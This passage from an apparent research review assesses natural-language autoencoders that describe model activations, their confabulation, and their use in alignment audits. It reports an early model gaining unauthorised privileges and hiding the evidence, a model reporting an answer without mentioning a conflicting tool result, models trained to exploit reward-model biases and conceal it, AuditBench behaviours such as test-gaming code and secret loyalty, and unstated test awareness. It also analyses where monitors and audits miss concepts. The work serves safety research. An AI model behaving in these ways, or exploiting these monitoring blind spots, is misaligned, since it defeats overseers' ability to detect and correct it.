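Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn from real descriptions, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and the NLA that Anthropic's researchers had released for each. The measurements used one activation from near the end of each of 96 chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as its topic or what the user asked for.
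2. The same model edits this account into as many as eight rivals, each with one or two false claims. For example, it might change "trademark" to "copyright".
3. Filters remove any rival whose new words occur in the conversation, or that a model with access to the conversation does not reject.
4. A judge, which is another language model, sees the NLA's description but not the conversation, and picks the account that the description supports.

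The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. But the rivals are all edits of one text, and a judge can sometimes spot the original from this alone. Denamganaï therefore repeats the test with the description of a different conversation, which gives a floor, and reports how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right description covers:

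$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, so the gain is 0.052/0.437, or 12%.

An easier version of the test replaced the alternatives with true descriptions of other conversations, so the task was only to identify the right conversation. For Qwen, the gains were 58–74%, depending on the method of comparison. They were much smaller when the alternatives were close but false.

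| What the judge read | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 92–100% | About 100% |
| The NLA's description | 12% | About 25% |
| An activation oracle's answer | Not tested | 19% |
| The logit lens's top 30 tokens | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The result for the conversation is near-perfect partly because the filters kept only rivals that a model could reject by reading the conversation. The oracle might also do better in other conditions, because Denamganaï gave it one general request, "Describe this text", which was not among its training questions, and an activation from a layer it was not trained on.

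A description can be accurate and still produce a low gain. For example, one that never mentions trademarks or copyright doesn't help the judge choose between them. Some of the detail the judge needed had probably also been lost before the verbaliser received the activation. A probe, here a simple linear model that predicts the content of the conversation from the activation, gained only 17%, and 5% when a paraphrase replaced the true account.

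Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, ranked the accounts from Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so a private code between Qwen's verbaliser and reconstructor does not explain Qwen's result. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage with Gemma's descriptions in one version of the test, but both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which never compares a description with a false alternative. A rough summary of a conversation is enough to distinguish it from other conversations, and training does not require the verbaliser to rule out a description that is nearly right but false.

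### Whether a hint caused an answer

An NLA is unnecessary for questions that the conversation settles. Denamganaï proves that for these questions, neither the activation nor the description can contain more relevant information than the conversation does. A second experiment therefore used a question that the conversation leaves open, namely whether a hint had caused the model's answer.

The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Some prompts included a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to find out whether it had changed the answer. Each case where it had was paired with a prompt in which the same hint pointed to the answer the model gave without a hint. In both cases the record contains a hint naming a letter, followed by that letter, so a reader cannot easily tell them apart.

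The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one, so a judge who knew the right answers could guess which hints had changed an answer. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also reported results for only the questions where every hint was wrong.

A linear probe on the activation could often detect whether the hint had caused the answer. It scored 0.72 and 0.73 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The descriptions for Qwen covered the question, its topic and the moment of answering. Using the descriptions gave a gain of at most 8%.

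"Hint" is an ordinary English word, so a lack of vocabulary was not the obstacle. Someone who read all 1,095 descriptions and concluded that hints had no influence would make the mistake in premise 4 of the argument for concern, though with an open vocabulary. But the result covers only one position in each prompt, and descriptions of activations from other positions might mention the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked, and checked whether a judge could tell from the description that the mark had misled the model. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and their improved NLA did no better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results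 are evidence against this, at least for other models and hints. Another explanation is that mentioning the hint does little to improve reconstruction.

### How many claims are false

A confabulation is a fluent but false statement in a description. To study confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the original text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but included a false claim that the text referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Most false claims were related to the text.

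The researchers described the activations at the last ten positions of each text, and claims that appeared at several positions were also more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs.

This advice can make readers miss unfamiliar concepts. A rare concept may be relevant at only one position and may be a detail rather than a theme, in which case a reader who follows the advice will discount it along with the confabulations.

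The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt it more than deleting false ones, so reconstruction favours truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the text hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the score rewards closeness rather than truth. Naming the wrong source from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor roughly locate the activation. Both patterns were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's thinking.

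*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic's researchers released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and checked each claim against the source text.

| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation picked from ten |
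|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The last column shows how often a language model, given only the description, picked out the text that came next. The descriptions identified that text very well, even though most of their claims failed the check. In one example, the source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description has "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of the invented surnames look a little like the real one, which may be why they help the reconstructor.

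These percentages overstate how much of the descriptions is false, because the check counts a claim as unsupported if the source text neither states nor implies it. A correct claim about what the model was planning to write could fail this check.

Whether training makes confabulation worse is also unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the different results.

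### Fluent error in place of silence

A method with a fixed list of concepts and a threshold can report that nothing on the list fits. A verbaliser, whose vocabulary is open, does not have this option because it is prompted to write four or five snippets of text about every activation, and it was trained on summaries that always listed several features. If an activation represents something the verbaliser cannot express, it will still write a fluent description, but the description will be wrong.

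The errors in free-text descriptions resemble those in labels chosen from a fixed list. "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is related to the Korean text but wrong, as "prague" and "lisbon" were for Rao and colleagues' bridge units. Invented details can be more convincing than a wrong label. "Lisbon" looks odd beside pictures of bridges, but a reader could mistake a made-up quotation in the right style for evidence.

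Accepting some false descriptions in exchange for fewer omissions is usually worthwhile for claims about the text, because a reader can check them against the original in seconds. It is less worthwhile for claims about what the model believes or intends, where an error looks the same as a discovery. An open vocabulary also doesn't prevent every omission, since the descriptions in the hint experiment left out something that English expresses easily.

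### Training descriptions to be more accurate

Bazzani and Mossing tried to train an NLA to make fewer false claims. After ordinary training, they trained it for 50 more steps with an extra reward, for which a language model credited verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The NLA became worse at naming concepts the researchers had added to the activations, but its other scores did not fall meaningfully.

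They had first applied this reward throughout training, and the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague claims are easier to get right, just as the label "animal" had perfect recall for the pet neuron. The judge can also check claims only against the text, so a verbaliser could learn to make fewer false claims about names and quotations while its claims about the model's thinking stayed as unreliable as before. A reader might then trust those claims more than they should.

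Training longer on reconstruction doesn't solve the problem either, because some of Bazzani and Mossing's scores fell while reconstruction was still improving. The NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts the researchers had added, but after the first 100 steps it got no better at judging the age of a blog's author. Developers therefore can't use the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training.

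A further test, closer to a real audit, gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible and kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as fake. But scores varied so much between training runs that the test was not used to compare NLAs.

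Lek and colleagues identify another fault in the reward, which is that it can give no credit for true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But NLAs rescale activations and reconstructions to length 1, and the lowest expected squared error is then

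$$2-2\|\mu\|,$$

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the description. The mean of the two horizontal activations is (0, 0), and so is the mean of all four. The best expected error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gains nothing by including this fact.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies which one and lowers the error. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information, with less growth in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. The reward still depends on predicting activations, so a false claim can be rewarded if it helps the prediction.

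### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to form hypotheses. They do not treat reconstruction as proof, so they test these hypotheses by other, often more demanding, methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it was relying on an answer it had worked out earlier. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

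Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is sound "exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can test hypotheses about ordinary behaviour, but they have no record of a model's hidden aims or beliefs to check a description against. Suppose researchers make the prompts more realistic, and fewer descriptions then mention that the model suspects a test. This would show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. It might be a belief about being tested, or only a representation of how artificial the prompt looks.

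The objection is strong for claims about a model's beliefs and intentions but weaker for claims about what caused its answer. Denamganaï checked whether a hint had caused an answer by running the question again without the hint, which required no access to the model's thoughts. Denamganaï acknowledges that claims about what a model plans or intends have no equivalent check.

Šekrst and Geld would keep using NLAs, but report identifying and characterising claims separately and mark the characterising ones as hypotheses until they pass a test. They would use the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest. They also suggest a test that takes fairly little effort. Researchers edit a characterising claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation does not change, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the claim. If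 it does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's own activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

Anthropic announced NLAs in May 2026 under the heading "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than the research paper makes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published that December, is more cautious. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey explains that the need for them is growing because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

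## Missing concepts in safety audits

Anthropic audits its models for unintended harmful aims and tendencies before releasing them, and it has used NLAs in several of these audits. A missing concept does more harm in an audit than in ordinary research, because auditors who find nothing may conclude that the model is safe to release.

Concepts that matter for safety are more likely than most to lack a label. They are rare in ordinary text, where there is little about, for example, how a model might mislead the program that grades it. They often combine several ideas, such as "gives only praise when the user works for its developer". And some may arise only in the model under study, so a list or dictionary made from other material will not include them.

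Rare concepts are mainly a problem for learned dictionaries, and enlarging the dictionary is an inefficient fix. According to *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), some of the added entries capture missing information, but others only refine what the dictionary already had.

Concepts that combine other concepts should be easier to label. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that a method with a fixed inventory can express only mixtures of the concepts in it, but a mixture is often enough, as "dog or cat" was for "pet". A concept peculiar to one model should be the hardest to label, because no outside source can supply a term for it.

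### A model trained to hide its objective

Language models learn partly from a reward model, a program that scores their answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and a language model can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of giving good answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this and conceal it, then had others try to find out what it was doing.

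Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training. In the first, the model's training text included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. According to this paper, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases when it answered users, and to hide that it was doing so.

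The result looks like dozens of unrelated quirks, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Auditors have to discover the connection, which is that the model does whatever it believes reward models favour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a model learns this general aim and not just a list of habits. The open model in that replication also came to act on listed biases that the second stage had left out.

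*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) notes that four teams audited the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The objective is a good test because it has all three properties that make a concept hard to label. Ordinary text does not mention the Oxford paper, the objective combines several ideas, and it exists only because of this model's training.

### The same tool with and without the documents

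Auditing agents, which are language models with tools for investigating another model, have since attempted the same audit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

One of the agents' tools was an SAE. They could find the objective when the SAE's training data included the synthetic documents, but failed when it didn't. This fits the tendency of SAEs to leave out rare concepts, since ordinary text rarely mentions reward-model bias.

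The success is weak evidence that SAEs can discover hidden aims, because the researchers knew which documents contained the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have been a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating documents. In a real audit, such documents might be extremely rare. A model might also form a harmful aim by connecting facts from many documents, none of which states the aim.

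### Comparing dictionary entries with descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text that contained none of the synthetic documents, and gave an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different combinations of tools. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. To succeed, the agent had to establish in its report that the audited model knew its quirks exploited documented biases of reward models.

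When agents could not search the training data, those with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The SAE had entries for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for something that brought out a quirk, applied the NLA to the answer, and found descriptions of the behaviour as one of the "known reward model biases". Some descriptions also mentioned the Oxford study. The NLA mainly contributed the concept that connected the quirks, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found.

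The labels here clearly described parts of a concept without conveying the whole. "Dog or cat" works as a label because dogs and cats make up nearly all of the category, but an auditor given a list of quirks still has to guess why one model has all of them.

The advantage of the NLA depended on what else the agent had.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
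|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of runs, up from under 3% | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, which had the synthetic documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

Agents that could search only the data from the first stage did better than agents that could search all the data. Those with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that bad behaviour starts there. Those limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An auditor who has the right documents and a rough idea of what to search for may not need an NLA.

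### Why the comparison favoured the NLA

The NLA's training text did not contain the synthetic documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from them. The SAE had no such advantage, so the comparison does not show that free text alone made the difference. The comparison is still a realistic test of what a developer could do, since a developer can start an NLA from any model it owns.

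An NLA can sometimes name a hidden concept without this advantage. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs made from the original models, and these named most of the secret words. But the secret words were ordinary ones that the original models already knew. Nobody has shown that an NLA made from a model that had never encountered the Oxford study could name it.

The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied both tools just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor who chose that layer would have learned roughly what the SAE showed, a set of quirks with nothing to connect them. In a real audit, the auditor would have no earlier research to identify the right layer.

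The researchers also changed the grading rules from the earlier study so that a report could win with evidence from inside the model as well as from its training data. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued reports with internal evidence, but it helps tools that read activations. The 12–15% cannot be compared with the earlier 13% because the rules, agent and software were different.

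### A relevant entry with an unhelpful label

The Llama replication complicates the case against SAEs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B with an existing SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They ranked the SAE's entries by activity at the start of the model's answers and examined the top 20. One entry was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote. The same entry was also active on mentions of the Oxford study.

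So the dictionary had an entry that linked the quirks. But in the original Llama model, the same entry responded mostly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry and machine learning. A labeller who saw only ordinary conversations would probably have called it "technical content", and an auditor who searched the labels for "reward" or "bias" would then have missed it.

Fine-tuning seems to have given an old entry a new use, which is a different problem from having no entry. An auditor could find the new use by relabelling the entries with examples from the audited model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an audit, so they do not know whether this entry would have led anyone to the objective. They also knew which biases to look for when they examined the entry.

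### Behaviours that agents miss even with good evidence

A single audited model could be unusual, but *AuditBench* provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best added tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall, and activation oracles helped somewhat more. *AuditBench* did not test NLAs.

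Some of its models test the effect of combining concepts. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. "Praise" and "Anthropic" are both easy to label, but none of the tools that read or alter activations helped agents find the connection. Agents found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, on two versions of the model, when a tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The users it wrote often claimed to work for Anthropic, which gave the agents a hypothesis to test.

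An SAE did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. On one version, agents identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. The SAE helped because agents could see active entries for AI governance and knew what to ask about. Its dictionary covered the concept because it was close enough to common topics. Activation oracles did better, with agents identifying the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

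In other cases, agents had good evidence and misread it. For a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests, the SAE showed entries about the input and output formats of programming contests, and agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. For a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, written summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Agents were limited by the set of problems they already knew, and better descriptions do not remove that limit.

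### Russian answers to English prompts

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected switches out of English to training data with untranslated answers, they examined five conversations, each switching to a different language. In all five, the NLA's early descriptions mentioned the eventual language but hardly ever any other foreign language, so these mentions are unlikely to be random.

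In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The word "vodka" in the prompt was an obvious possible cause of the Russian answer, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

An audit that began with a list of worrying concepts would probably not have included "the user's real first language", although the words are ordinary. A dictionary might well have had entries for Russian and for non-native speakers. With the descriptions, nobody had to choose the concept first. However, the descriptions did not reveal the problem itself. Anyone could see that the answers were in Russian, so researchers already knew which conversations to examine. They would not have that clue if the behaviour were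 hidden.

### Unstated awareness of being tested

Anthropic tests how its models behave in invented situations. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. If a model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without saying so.

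To look for signs of test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from Claude Opus 4.6's answers in each conversation and generated a description for each. A grading model counted a conversation as showing test awareness if at least one description referred to a test. The grader's labels matched human judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated suspicion. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. In ordinary use of its chatbot, the figure was under 1%.

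With 50 chances per conversation, even rare errors can add up. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, then

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

of conversations would count as aware. The low figure for ordinary use shows that errors are rarer than this there, but they could be more common in descriptions of exam-like questions. The researchers had particular difficulty making the grader separate references to a test from accurate remarks about a question's format.

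They could not check the model's belief directly, so they used three comparisons in which it ought to change.

1. *Tests and real use.* They compared evaluations with conversations from ordinary use. Of 50 internal coding conversations, the measure flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.
2. *Altered activations.* They added a direction that represents being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations in this comparison, adding it raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
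3. *More realistic prompts.* They had Claude rewrite prompts from eleven evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together these make it likely that the measure tracks something related to testing, but they do not resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection that the model may only represent how artificial a prompt looks. The percentages also do not estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test, because the rule of counting any one of 50 descriptions is arbitrary.

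The measure can miss a suspicion even when the model states it. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Fifty positions are a small sample of an answer thousands of tokens long, so they could miss a short statement. But even descriptions of positions right next to the statement did not mention a test.

Auditors have found other unstated reasoning in the same way. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In audits of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

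### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an auditor searches a model's labels for a dangerous concept and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on coverage, c, the chance that the vocabulary has a term for the concept, and detection, d, the chance that the method reports the concept when a term exists. If the concept is present, the chance of missing it is

$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{present})=1-cd.$$

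If the vocabulary has terms for 60% of dangerous concepts and the method detects 80% of those, the probability of missing a dangerous concept is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Among 100 models with one dangerous concept each, the audit would find the concept in 48. It would miss 40 because the vocabulary lacks the term and another 12 because the method fails to report it.

Repeating the search helps detect only concepts that the vocabulary has a term for. If three runs made independent errors, together they would detect 99.2% of those concepts but still miss about 40% of all concepts. A second method with a different vocabulary could find some of the rest. If it had the same success rate and its failures were independent of the first method's, the chance that both would miss a concept would be 0.52 × 0.52, or about 27%. If both vocabularies lacked the same terms, that chance would be about 42%.

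Average coverage overstates the coverage of dangerous concepts if they are harder to cover than others. If coverage for them is 20%, the same method misses 84% of them.

An empty search should still lower an auditor's suspicion somewhat. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the concept is present, and the method never gives false alarms. After an empty search, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.52}{0.1\times0.52+0.9}\approx 5.5\%.$$

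It would be about 2.2% with full coverage and stay at 10% with no coverage, so what the auditor can infer depends on the vocabulary.

| Vocabulary | What an empty search makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed concept list | Listed concepts that the method usually finds | Unlisted concepts, which may appear under a neighbouring label |
| The model's tokens | Concepts with single-token names, at the positions examined | Phrases, and concepts the model uses without being inclined to write them |
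| Learned dictionary | Concepts with a working and correctly labelled entry | Concepts too rare in the SAE's training data, and entries that changed their role in the audited model |
| Answers to questions | The property in the question, if the answers are usually right | Anything nobody asked about |
| Free-text descriptions | Concepts that the descriptions usually mention, at the layer and positions examined | Concepts at other layers or positions, concepts that help reconstruction little, and anything English cannot express |

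With a closed vocabulary, the auditor can often check whether a concept is covered by looking for the term. Free text can cover nearly anything English can express, so almost all the uncertainty is about detection. Detection rates can be very low, as in Denamganaï's experiment, where none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned the hints.

The practical way to measure the product cd is to plant a concept in a copy of the model and count how often auditors find it. The experiments with hidden objectives and behaviours do this for whole audits. If an agent with an NLA finds a planted objective in 15% of runs, one unsuccessful run lowers a 10% suspicion that a model has such an objective only to about 8.6%. The suspicion should perhaps fall even less, because *AuditBench* warns that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely in training.
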